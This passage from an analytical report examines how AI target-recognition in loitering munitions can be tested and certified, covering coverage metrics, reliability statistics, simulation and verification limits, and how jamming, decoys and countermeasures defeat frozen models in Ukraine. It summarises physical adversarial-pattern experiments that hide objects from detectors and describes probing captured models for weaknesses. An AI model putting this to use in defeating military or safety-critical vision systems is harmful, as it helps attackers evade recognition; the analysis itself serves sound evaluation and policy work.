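The munition's coverage is 14 out of 14 for single conditions (t = 1), 55 out of 71 (77 percent) for pairs (t = 2), and 47 out of 120 (39 percent) for full combinations (t = 4). A developer who reports "coverage" without giving t could mean any of these figures.

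Testing all 120 combinations would take at least 120 trials, and in practice many more, because one success in each would prove little. Pairwise testing needs fewer trials because it only requires every pair of conditions to occur together at least once. There are 20 ways to pair a terrain with a countermeasure condition, and each trial can include only one of them, so at least 20 trials are necessary. Twenty are also enough, as this design shows.

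| Terrain | None | Net | Cage | Smoke | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Clear, day | Rain, night | Snow, day | Clear, night | Rain, day |
| Woodland | Rain, night | Snow, day | Clear, night | Rain, day | Snow, night |
| Town | Snow, day | Clear, night | Rain, day | Snow, night | Clear, day |
| Mountain | Clear, night | Rain, day | Snow, night | Clear, day | Rain, night |

Pairwise testing covers every pair of conditions from different dimensions, such as town and rain, in at least one trial. It saves more trials as engineers add dimensions. Adding six target types, three distances and four viewing angles raises the number of combinations from 120 to 8,640, but the minimum number of trials for pairwise testing rises only to 30.

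Twelve of the 20 trials, a share of 0.6, use a combination of conditions that is missing from the developers' images. If the share were zero, the testers would have tried only combinations that were in the training data.

### What do the missing trials cost?

The 20 trials leave 100 combinations untested and include only 80 of the 154 possible sets of three conditions. For example, no trial in the table, on any terrain, has a tank under a net in snow at night. The trials cover nets in snow by day, nets at night without snow, and snow at night without nets. The munition could pass all of them and still fail when the three conditions occur together, because the net hides the tank's outline, darkness removes its colour and snow covers its tracks.

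Pairwise testing is justified by experience with ordinary software, where most failures involve only a few interacting parameters, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). EASA also wants developers to evaluate a model's performance on all pairs of domain parameters, and it expects the test data to cover the whole domain. But image models may not fail in the same way as ordinary software. A certificate based on the 20 trials would therefore depend on the assumption that no serious fault needs three conditions at once. Testers could reduce the risk of missing such a fault by covering every set of three conditions, but this would take at least 60 trials, half of the full 120.

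### Telling commanders when not to launch

Despite these gaps, a written domain gives a commander something to check before firing. ISO calls the aim "informed safety", meaning that users know what a system can and cannot do. Suppose testers find that the munition performs well except in towns and in snow. Excluding both leaves 60 of the 120 combinations, which an officer can compare with a map and a weather forecast in a minute or two. Knowing only that the model is 95 percent accurate would be much less useful, since that figure might come mostly from tests on tanks in sunny fields.

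A written domain also helps investigators after a mistake. If the munition hits a tractor in permitted conditions, the test evidence was probably too weak. If somebody fired it in snow, investigators should look first at the decision to launch. Developers can also use the empty combinations as a list of the images they need for the next between-mission update.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

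An enemy can respond to a weapon's certificate by changing the conditions in which the weapon is used, whereas a car's certificate has no effect on the weather. If the enemy learns that the munition performs poorly in snow, its tank crews can wait for snow before they move. In the earlier example, the share of encounters in snow might rise from 10 to 60 percent, with 30 percent in rain and 10 percent in clear weather. With the same developers' images as before, D would rise from 0.25 to about 2.5, roughly five times the level that counts as a fail.

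The same problem limits how far testers can shorten their list of conditions to test. In the VerticalCAS study, Stefani and colleagues would let developers leave out very unlikely combinations of conditions if the regulator agreed. Weapon testers can still leave out physically impossible combinations, but an enemy has a reason to create unlikely ones if they were never tested.

An enemy can also exploit a munition's safe response to leaving its domain. If smoke is outside the domain and the munition breaks off its attack whenever it detects smoke, smoke becomes a cheap and reliable defence. The army may still prefer this to a munition that attacks the wrong vehicle, but it will want to extend the domain to smoke as soon as it can.

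The engineers also won't know every relevant dimension when they make their list. Before tank crews began to weld cages over their vehicles, testers had little reason to include cages. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a measure from automated driving that could help: the share of recorded driving data that fits the developer's catalogue of scenarios. If a tenth of battlefield video fits none of the munition's categories, the engineers have probably missed something. But this measure can reveal a new countermeasure only after the enemy has used it and somebody has recorded it.

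A domain can also be too narrow to be useful. When developers cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough in its stated conditions, the University of York advises restricting the conditions further. For a weapon, several modest restrictions can add up to a severe one. Suppose the limits on terrain, weather and countermeasures each allow 70 percent of the missions an army expects, and the limit on light allows 60 percent. If these are independent, only about 21 percent of missions remain. An army under attack, unlike a car owner, may be unable to wait for the rain to stop and might use the munition outside its domain. Officials could write a broader domain, but the tests might not support it. The Department of Defense lists requirements that are too broad or too narrow among the common problems in testing autonomous systems.

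### What the written conditions leave out

A model can perform very differently on two photographs that both belong to "farmland, clear, day, no countermeasure". One might show a tank on dark ploughed soil at noon, and the other the same tank on pale stubble with a long evening shadow. If the model relies on the contrast with dark soil, it could succeed on the first photograph and fail on the second. Either photograph alone would be enough to mark that combination of conditions as covered.

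EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background and suggests adding methods that work on the images themselves. In their VerticalCAS study, Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, because it shows which conditions testers tried but not whether the model behaved correctly. They add that similar inputs can end up far apart in a model's internal representation, while very different inputs can end up close together. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

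*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) measured part of this gap by examining how well coverage anticipates a model's classification errors. Coverage anticipated errors better when measured in a learned feature space, where examples of different classes lie further apart, than in the data's original features. This suggests that the choice of dimensions matters a great deal. But the study did not test a written list of conditions such as "farmland" and "snow", so it is only indirect evidence about a weapon's certificate. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, describe similar work for the Pentagon's operational test office. There seems to be no public study of how often a weapon's model fails in conditions where it had already passed.

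Testers could use the model's learned features to find images that the written domain groups together but the model processes differently. A commander would have little use for the result, because an abstract feature can't be compared with a weather forecast. Retraining also changes the features, so testers would have to repeat the analysis for every between-mission update, whereas a written limit such as "do not use in snow" means the same thing for every version.

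## How much can testing before launch prove?

Suppose testers fly the example munition 300 times over farmland on clear days, with no countermeasures, and it never fails. That record supports a claim that it fails less than 1 percent of the time in those conditions. To support a claim of less than 0.01 percent, they would need about 30,000 flights without a failure. Both calculations assume that the munition and the conditions in war are the same as in the tests.

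### The rule of three

Let p be the unknown probability that the munition fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p that would give a clean record only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call the result a 95 percent upper confidence limit, and for 300 trials without a failure it is 0.99 percent. A munition with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would produce such a record at most about 5 percent of the time. This does not mean that the failure rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 1 percent.

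| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials in one combination of conditions | Clean trials in all 120 combinations | Expected failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 3,600 | 1,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | 36,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 360,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 3.6 million | 1 |

At Ukraine's wartime rate of use, 36,000 flights would consume almost 11 months' worth of Hornets. Testers can save munitions by flying the camera and computer on a reusable aircraft, but they still have to provide the tanks, nets, snow and smoke.

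A clean record is also hard to achieve. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the claimed maximum of 1 percent, has about a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. After one failure, testers need 473 trials in total to support the same claim. Developers who want to pass with 300 trials therefore need a munition with a true failure rate far below 1 percent.

A failure rate also has to cover only one type of failure. Missing a tank and attacking a tractor are different errors, and 300 flights over fields without tractors provide no evidence about how often the weapon would attack a tractor.

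Testers could instead run only 300 trials, spread at random over all 120 combinations, but the results would support a claim only about the average failure rate. A munition that always fails against a tank under a net in snow at night, and never fails otherwise, has an average failure rate of 0.83 percent. There is about an 8 percent chance that the 300 trials would never include that combination, in which case the munition would pass them all.

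### Very rare failures

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before drones used neural networks. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies around the clock would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

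A good score on single images can also mislead. In their model, software that handles K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) chance of failing at least once in time t. At ten images a second, the example munition's software would process 12,000 images in a 20-minute flight. To keep the chance of any error below 1 percent, it could misread only about one image in 1.2 million. This overstates the difficulty, since successive images are nearly identical and designers can require several detections in a row before an attack. But 99.9 percent accuracy per image would still mean about 12 misread images per flight.

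Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Such targets suit airliners, but numbers can also be useful for more modest ones. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

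*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles. For injuries and crashes, which are much more common, a few million failure-free miles could be enough.

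Waymo's commercial fleet has now covered almost that distance, with 271 million miles driven without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). The company gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough to use.

### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually have some evidence before they begin, such as the performance of similar weapons or results from the developer's own trials. Freeman and colleagues developed Bayesian methods that combine results from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests with those from simulations. Testers using these methods begin with a probability for each possible failure rate and revise these probabilities as results arrive.

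The difficulty is choosing the starting probabilities, called a prior. When failures are rare, the answer may depend more on the prior than on the tests. In conservative Bayesian inference, testers state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90 percent confident that the failure rate is 0.1 percent or lower". *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the method then takes the least favourable result from all the priors that fit this statement.

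Let a be the testers' initial confidence that the munition meets its engineering goal g, and let b be the failure rate they want to rule out. After n clean trials, they can be at least this confident that the true rate is below b:

a(1 − g)^n / [a(1 − g)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

In the worst case, a good munition barely meets the goal, and a bad one is only slightly worse than b. Such a bad munition is harder to catch than a much worse one, which would probably have failed during the tests.

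With a goal of a 0.1 percent failure rate and a limit of 1 percent, testers who start with 90 percent confidence need 83 clean trials to reach 95 percent. Those who start with 50 percent need 326, and those with 10 percent need 569. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern for cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers needed 69 million miles instead of the 275 million, while one who was 10 percent confident needed 476 million.

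Their case for 90 percent confidence relied on simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, that engineers can verify by conventional means. The munition's timer and map boundary could justify similar confidence that it will stay within its limits, but not that it will choose the right targets.

A failure also adds more to the testing required under this method. For a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the optimistic assessor needs about 186 million miles with no deaths, but Zhao and colleagues calculate that a single death raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles.

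Neither the classical nor the Bayesian calculation works if testers count similar trials as independent. Suppose a test consists of 30 flights a day for ten days, with the same vehicles and light each day. If same-day results have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard approximation from survey sampling makes the 300 flights worth about 77 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 1 percent to almost 4 percent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case even the slightest correlation can make a claim dangerously optimistic. When prior evidence is weak, more failure-free runs can eventually reduce an assessor's justified confidence, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022).

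Crude records can also lead assessors to conclusions that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that this could happen even when assessors tried to be cautious, if their logs counted failures but not their type, such as a false alarm or a missed danger. A log that records only "no tank destroyed" is just as crude, because it doesn't show whether the munition missed a tank or hit a tractor.

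### When the tested model is not the one in use

The RAND argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Strigini (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. The first half of that assumption is that the system used in the field is the same as the one that was tested.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new software version needs. In their example, a developer installs new software in a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no more miles. One who is 99 percent sure needs another 19 million, and one who is 80 percent sure needs another 170 million, more than the original version needed. By the same formula, the example munition, after 83 clean flights, needs 24 more if the assessor is 99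 percent sure and 218 more if the assessor is 80 percent sure. Updating between missions creates this problem once per version, while people still have time to retest.

Onboard learning can change a model during a flight, when nobody can retest it. Butler and Finelli noted that a system whose failure rate varies during a mission needs more testing than one whose rate is constant, because testers must examine it in the states it might reach at each moment.

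Testers could partly get around this by leaving learning switched on and treating each complete flight as one trial. Three hundred flights without a failure would then support a 1 percent limit on the failure rate of the starting model and its learning method together, as long as every munition starts from the same parameters and learns only during its own flight. But the result would depend on the order in which each munition sees things as well as on what it sees, so testers would have far more conditions to sample. The limit also would not cover a reusable drone that keeps what it learns, because each later flight would start with a model that nobody had tested.

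### When the battlefield differs from the test range

The second half of the assumption fails for frozen models too. Let A be the set of situations in which a frozen model makes a mistake. Its error rate in tests is Q(A), the share of test situations that belong to A, and its error rate in use is P(A). The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of situations:

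TV(P, Q) = max over all sets S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

Because A is one of those sets, it follows that

P(A) ≤ Q(A) + TV(P, Q)

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) includes a short proof of the general version, in which errors can have different degrees of severity.

If the distance is 5 percentage points, a tested error limit of 1 percent becomes 6 percent in use. For example, 5 percent of the vehicles on the battlefield might be tanks with a new type of cage, and the model might fail on all of them. It might also recognise them all, and the error rate would hardly change. The formula gives the worst case, which testers can't rule out without images of the new cage.

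When conditions fall into separate categories, the distance between two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares. The munition's images (85 percent clear weather, 14 percent rain and 1 percent snow) are 25 points away from the mix that planners expected (60, 30 and 10 percent) and 75 points away from the enemy's snowy mix (10, 30 and 60 percent). At 75 points, a certificate based on the average result provides very little assurance.

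Testers can get much better estimates by measuring the failure rate in each condition separately. Say the munition fails in 0.5 percent of trials in clear weather, 1 percent in rain and 8 percent in snow. Its average failure rate is then 0.65 percent on the test mix, 1.4 percent on the planners' mix and about 5 percent on the enemy's mix. All three are far below the worst-case limits.

This is the best argument for the 36,000 trials. If the failure rate is below 1 percent in every combination, it is below 1 percent for any mix of them, so the enemy can't push it above that by choosing the weather. However, each of the 120 limits has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. To be 95 percent confident in all of them at once, testers would need about 775 trials without a failure in each combination, or 93,000 altogether. Even then, the certificate would cover only changes in the mix of conditions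 on the testers' list, not a condition missing from it, such as a new cage.

An army also cannot easily measure the distance in wartime. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same inequality for software that detects machine-written text. According to the paper, a numerical guarantee needs a justified upper limit on the distance, and a small sample from actual use does not provide one unless testers also make assumptions about how the inputs can vary. Even if a few dozen videos from the front revealed a new cage, they could not show that nothing else had changed.

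### What simulation can contribute

A simulator can run thousands of flights overnight and can simulate snow in July. In its guidebook on testing AI, the Department of Defense recommends that simulations use the weapon's actual software, on the intended operating system and processors, because any substitute could hide important failures. The simulator also has to reproduce the camera, the surroundings and the timing of each signal.

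To validate a simulator, testers fly a live trial, recreate the scene in the simulator and compare the model's results. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on artificial rain in tests of driverless cars, covers two questions that apply to any such comparison. The first is whether testers can measure the gap between simulated and real conditions, and the second is whether that gap changes the test's conclusions. Setting a rain machine to a nominal intensity is not enough if its drops affect the camera differently from natural rain.

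Recent results for image models show that the gap between synthetic and real images can be large. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) describes an object detector trained only on synthetic images. It found 98.5 percent of the objects in new synthetic images but 75.5 percent of those in real ones. Its precision fell only from 99.5 to 97.4 percent, so most of its errors on real images were missed objects, not false detections. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) reports a gap of about 4 to 7 points for industrial parts on a common detection score, and 14 to 16 points on a stricter score that depends more on how precisely the model draws boxes around objects. Adding one to five real images to the training set closed most of the gap.

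These detectors learned from synthetic images, so a model trained on real battlefield video might show a smaller gap between simulated and real performance, or a gap in the other direction. Factories are also easier to simulate than battlefields. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review that also covers drone imagery, lists object appearance, weather, sensors, backgrounds and scene layout among the causes of such gaps, and an enemy can change several of them.

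Matching results in simulation and reality may still be misleading. A model could recognise a simulated tank by its turret and a real one by its shadow, then fail on a cloudy day when the real tank casts no clear shadow. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared the parts of real and simulated scenes that determined the outputs of three frozen driving models. They found that similar-looking scenes and matching outputs were at best weak and inconsistent signs that a model had relied on the same evidence in both. Their method helps testers diagnose problems with a simulator, but they do not present it as a safety certificate.

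Simulated flights also can't replace live ones as statistical evidence. Suppose the munition completes a million simulated flights without a failure, and 300 live flights all agree with their simulated versions. The million flights support an upper limit of 0.0003 percent on the failure rate in the simulator. But the 300 comparisons only show that simulated and live flights disagree less than 1 percent of the time, so the limit for real flights is still about 1 percent. The 300 live flights would have supported that limit without the simulator.

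The simulator adds more evidence about conditions that nobody has flown in, provided that the gap between simulated and real results is no larger there. The Department of Defense cautions that its validation methods cannot establish this where live data are missing and a system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear. Simulation is therefore better for finding faults than for proving that there are none. If the munition attacks a simulated tractor at dusk, testers can repeat the scenario with a real tractor to check whether the fault is real.

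### Can mathematics replace the missing trials?

Formal verification means trying to prove how a network behaves for every input in a defined set without testing each one. A typical claim is that a model will give a photograph the same label even if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. Verification software calculates the range of values each layer of the network could produce. If the final range is too wide to settle the question, the software divides the set of inputs into smaller parts and repeats the calculation for each. It may prove the claim, find a counterexample or run out of time.

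Where such a proof is possible, it is stronger than any number of trials without a failure. But verification "remains an open problem", according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One network in the competition, for avoiding aircraft collisions, has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The largest, an image classifier from 2014, has 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters. Its problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every input value.

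Vision transformers, a newer type of image model, are harder to verify. The competition's two examples have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers reduced the number of layers and other components. They classify 32-by-32-pixel images and are right only about 60 percent of the time. The claims to be proved cover changes to each pixel of at most 1/255 of its range. A practical target-recognition model would probably be much larger and process much larger images.

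Defining which images a proof must cover may be a harder problem than scale. Engineers can specify that every pixel changes by at most 1/255, but nobody has a mathematical definition of every image that shows a tank under a cage. A proof that covers small pixel changes to 10,000 photographs would not cover a tank seen from a new angle.

One of the competition's problems suggests a partial solution. A second network generates road scenes from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. Verification software can then check the two networks together over ranges of those five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The proof applies only to scenes the second network can generate, so engineers still have to show that those scenes resemble real ones.

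Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to a boundary can appear or disappear depending on how a computer runs the network. A proof about a model on a workstation may therefore not hold exactly for a compressed version on a cheap chip.

For now, formal verification suits the munition's simpler parts, such as its timer, its map boundary and perhaps a small steering network. It could also help with bounded adaptation, because engineers can treat two or three adjustable values as extra inputs and try to prove a claim for their whole permitted range. Each proof applies to one set of fixed parameters, so it would no longer hold after retraining or open-ended learning.

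### Which trials should come next?

Test results for a frozen model accumulate. If an army fires 300 munitions from its stock at a test range this year and 300 more next year, all without failure, it has 600 trials of the same parameters, and the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Engineers can also replay the images from a failed flight through the same model to look for the cause.

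But the results apply only to the conditions that testers sampled. If none of the 600 flights involved a caged tank and a fifth of the enemy's tanks now have cages, the weapon could fail against every caged tank, so the upper limit on its overall failure rate is about 20 percent. Another 3,000 failure-free flights against tanks without cages would hardly change that limit, whereas 30 against caged tanks would reduce it to roughly 2 percent.

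## How fast do countermeasures make a frozen model obsolete?

In the best-documented case, Russia took about six months to make Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, nearly useless. Researchers collected data on almost 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The confirmed hit rate fell from a high of 55 percent early in 2023 to 7 percent in July and 6 percent in August, according to Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. The cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million.

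Excalibur has no AI model, but like the example munition, it follows a fixed program that nobody can change after firing. The Russians defeated it by jamming the satellite signal. In Business Insider's *Russia's jamming of American weapons in Ukraine* (2024), the electronic warfare expert Thomas Withington calls such jamming relatively straightforward.

The figures have some weaknesses. Ukraine's own assessments, obtained by The Washington Post, describe the same fall, but according to them, crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and many impacts were not observed. Guided shells from other countries, including some that did not rely on GPS, also became less effective, and it is unclear why. Jamming was probably the main cause of Excalibur's decline but may not have been the only one.

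Based on tests before fielding, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, estimated in 2014 that one version of the shell was 97 percent reliable, above the required 90 percent. That estimate may have been accurate, but reliability measures whether a shell functions, and a working shell can still miss if it can't receive the satellite signal.

The JDAM, a kit that adds GPS guidance to an ordinary bomb, lost accuracy even faster. It surprised the Russians when it arrived in February 2023, but within weeks jamming was making bombs miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites leaked American documents from the time that point to the same problem. The manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May, but the Russians then stepped up their jamming, and hit rates reached their lowest point in July. Even so, The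 Washington Post reports that more than 60 percent of the bombs hit their targets for much of the year, so the kit never became useless the way Excalibur did.

Debates about military software often cite a faster decline for Excalibur. In *Too Critical to Fail*, his March 2024 testimony to Congress, Patt said the hit rate fell from 70 to 6 percent in six weeks. If the decline was steady, the rate halved about every 12 days, compared with about every two months in the monthly data. The monthly data are the better guide because they cover a known number of shells over known dates.

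### How often do drones have to change?

Most estimates for drones come from people who work with or write about them. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes the war correspondent David Kirichenko. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* quotes Maria Berlinska, who leads a Ukrainian project called Victory Drones.

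| What changes | Reported interval | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new weapon passes its peak | About 2 weeks | Patt | Testimony |
| A radio needs reprogramming or replacing | About 3 months | Patt | Testimony |
| Long-range drones get major modifications | 4 to 6 weeks | Molloy | Interviews and published reports |
| Drone technology in general needs a new solution | 1 week to about 3 months | Molloy | Interviews and published reports |
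| One side counters the other's change | A few months, sometimes a few weeks | CEPA | One correspondent's judgment |
| Technology at the front changes noticeably | Several months | UNITED24 Media | One speaker's judgment |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they cover how often people change something, and none of them measures how long an unchanged weapon stays useful. An army may modify a drone that still works. The people quoted may also influence one another, since they follow the same war and often talk to the same units.

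Most of the changes also have little to do with AI models. In 2023, drone operators mainly used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. Within two years they had spread across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jammer makers had to follow. Russia's long-range Geran drones, which navigate by satellite, had antennas with four to six channels in 2023 and usually at least 12 by mid-2026. More channels make an antenna harder to jam. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in September that Ukraine expected versions with 20 elements that month. A bigger antenna requires new hardware, so this race would continue at much the same speed even if every drone's software were perfect.

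Some data show how fast defenders recover. In the summer of 2026, Ukraine intercepted 50 to 60 percent of Russia's new jet-powered drones. By early December the rate was 77.4 percent, according to Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, so the share getting through fell by roughly half in a few months. These interception rates do not show whether the drones' guidance still works.

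Another of Patt's figures is the closest thing to direct evidence that frequent software updates help. Ukrainian units that can reprogram their own drones are about 50 percent effective, while those that depend on companies and longer supply chains struggle to reach 20 percent. Units with good programmers may also have better pilots and more money, so updates probably don't explain the whole difference.

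### Fooling a camera

Radio jamming has no direct effect on a vision model because the model's input is light. Armies adopted onboard guidance largely to counter jamming, and in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Horowitz lists greater autonomy among the reasons for Ukraine's recent success. To defeat a vision model, an enemy has to change the camera's image or how the model interprets it. There is much less evidence on how well this works in war.

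It is unclear how well the models work even against an enemy who uses no countermeasures. Molloy concluded in mid-2026 that AI guidance for the final approach was still "immature and unreliable at scale" and might take one to five years to mature. That seems hard to reconcile with CSIS's high estimated success rate for autonomous navigation, or with Ukraine's heavy use of Hornets.

The two views may concern different tasks. In most of the attacks behind the CSIS figure, a person had already picked the target, and the software only had to reach it. One of Molloy's interviewees described an even simpler method, in which the operator locks the drone onto a point and it flies there without GPS or video. This works only if the target stays still. The example munition has the harder task of finding a tank by itself and rejecting everything else. The number of Hornets launched shows that Ukraine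 finds them useful, but not how often they chose the right object.

Both armies try to hide from drones. Molloy describes decoys, nets and multispectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from more than one kind of sensor. Crews have also welded cages onto tanks, trucks and civilian cars to physically stop drones, but a cage also changes the outline that a model has learned to recognise.

There appears to be no public field study of how often any of these measures has fooled a model. Such a study would be difficult. If a drone lands in a field beside a netted tank, its model may have failed to detect the tank, its battery may have died, or a jammer may have sent it off course earlier. To tell which, investigators would need the drone's own images, which rarely survive.

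Weather provides a better-documented example. In November 2025 a Russian column drove into Pokrovsk under thick fog that had blinded Ukrainian reconnaissance for days. The Russians didn't need to know anything about Ukrainian software to exploit the fog. Soon afterwards, according to CEPA, thermal cameras began to replace ordinary ones on a significant share of Ukraine's small drones. Changing the camera would also have meant retraining a frozen model, because a network trained on colour images of tanks can't be expected to recognise them by their heat.

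### What happens in controlled experiments?

Researchers have measured physical deception much more carefully outside war. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, tried to make a stop sign invisible to YOLO v2, then a leading object detector. They computed patterns to disrupt the detector, printed them as a poster or stickers, put them on a sign and filmed it. In the laboratory, YOLO v2 missed the sign in more than 85 percent of video frames. Outdoors, it missed it in 72.5 percent of frames with the poster and 63.5 percent with the stickers.

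They then tested the poster on Faster R-CNN, a detector it was not designed to fool. It fooled the detector in 85.9 percent of frames in the laboratory, but only 40.2 percent outdoors. A pattern made for one model can therefore fool another, though it seems to lose much of its effect in realistic conditions.

Patterns are harder to use on soft, moving surfaces. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) printed a pattern on a shirt to hide its wearer from YOLO v2. The pattern worked 74 percent of the time when they added it to images digitally and 57 percent of the time on a real shirt. An earlier method that did not account for wrinkles in the cloth worked 18 percent of the time. A pattern on a camouflage net might also work less well when the net moves in the wind.

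These experiments show that an enemy can design a physical object to exploit a particular model, and that the object can work while looking to a person like an ordinary sign with graffiti on it. The percentages can't be applied directly to weapons, because the detectors are old, the objects were signs and people, and the cameras did not dive toward them from several hundred metres up. The percentage of frames in which a pattern defeats the detector also overstates the protection a tank would get. A munition that processes ten images a second may need only a second or so of correct detections to attack, and it could get them even if the pattern defeats most of the frames.

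### Decoys in Kosovo

Deception worked well long before weapons used AI models. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, partly to destroy the army fighting in Kosovo. Yugoslav troops hid their vehicles and put out dummies. *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, published in Newsweek in 2000, describes fake guns made from logs on old truck wheels and a fake bridge of plastic sheeting that pilots "destroyed" several times while the real one stood nearby.

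Estimates of the damage differ widely. At the end of the war, American officials said about 120 tanks had been destroyed. NATO later counted 93 successful strikes on tanks. Newsweek reported that Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks.

Decoys are not the only possible explanation for this gap. The Yugoslavs could have towed away damaged tanks before the investigators arrived, and pilots who flew high to avoid air defences may have missed real targets or reported the same one twice. The case is still a warning for anyone who expects a model to recognise decoys, because these human pilots and analysts knew that their enemy used them.

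People did have one advantage over the example munition. Once an analyst worked out that a bridge was plastic, every pilot could hear about it the next morning, whereas a frozen model would keep attacking plastic bridges until somebody replaced it.

### Why is a frozen model especially exposed?

An enemy can study a frozen model at leisure. Some munitions fail to explode, and in the Zaporizhzhia case the drone's computer survived well enough for Ukrainian experts to read its code. With an intact copy, engineers can run the model on thousands of pictures of painted, covered and caged tanks and see which ones it fails to detect, without risking a vehicle. The results apply to every munition with the same parameters. Encryption would slow the engineers down, but they could still watch what the munitions attack.

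In the stop-sign experiment, the poster worked much less often outdoors against an unfamiliar detector, Faster R-CNN, than against the one it was designed for. Replacing a model between missions could similarly reduce the advantage an enemy gains from knowing the old one. The reduction might be smaller than the experiment suggests, because Faster R-CNN is a different kind of network, and a retrained version of the same network could keep more of the old weakness.

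Identical copies also make it less useful to fire several munitions at one target. Suppose each munition has a 50 percent chance of recognising a particular tank. If their errors were independent, the chance that ten munitions would all miss it would be about one in a thousand. But if the model recognises half of all tanks and never recognises those with a certain cage, all ten would miss a caged tank. A commander who knew only the 50 percent average would badly misjudge the odds that at least one munition would recognise the target.

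A munition's model can become outdated in storage, even if the enemy has not developed countermeasures aimed at that munition in particular. Tank crews in Ukraine welded on cages to protect against other drones, and a model trained in 2021 to recognise tanks would have become less reliable as a result, even if it had never been used. Excalibur's effectiveness began to fall after the Russians had faced it in battle. A munition stored for ten years could therefore be out of date on its first flight and then lose much of its remaining value within months, once the enemy begins to study it.

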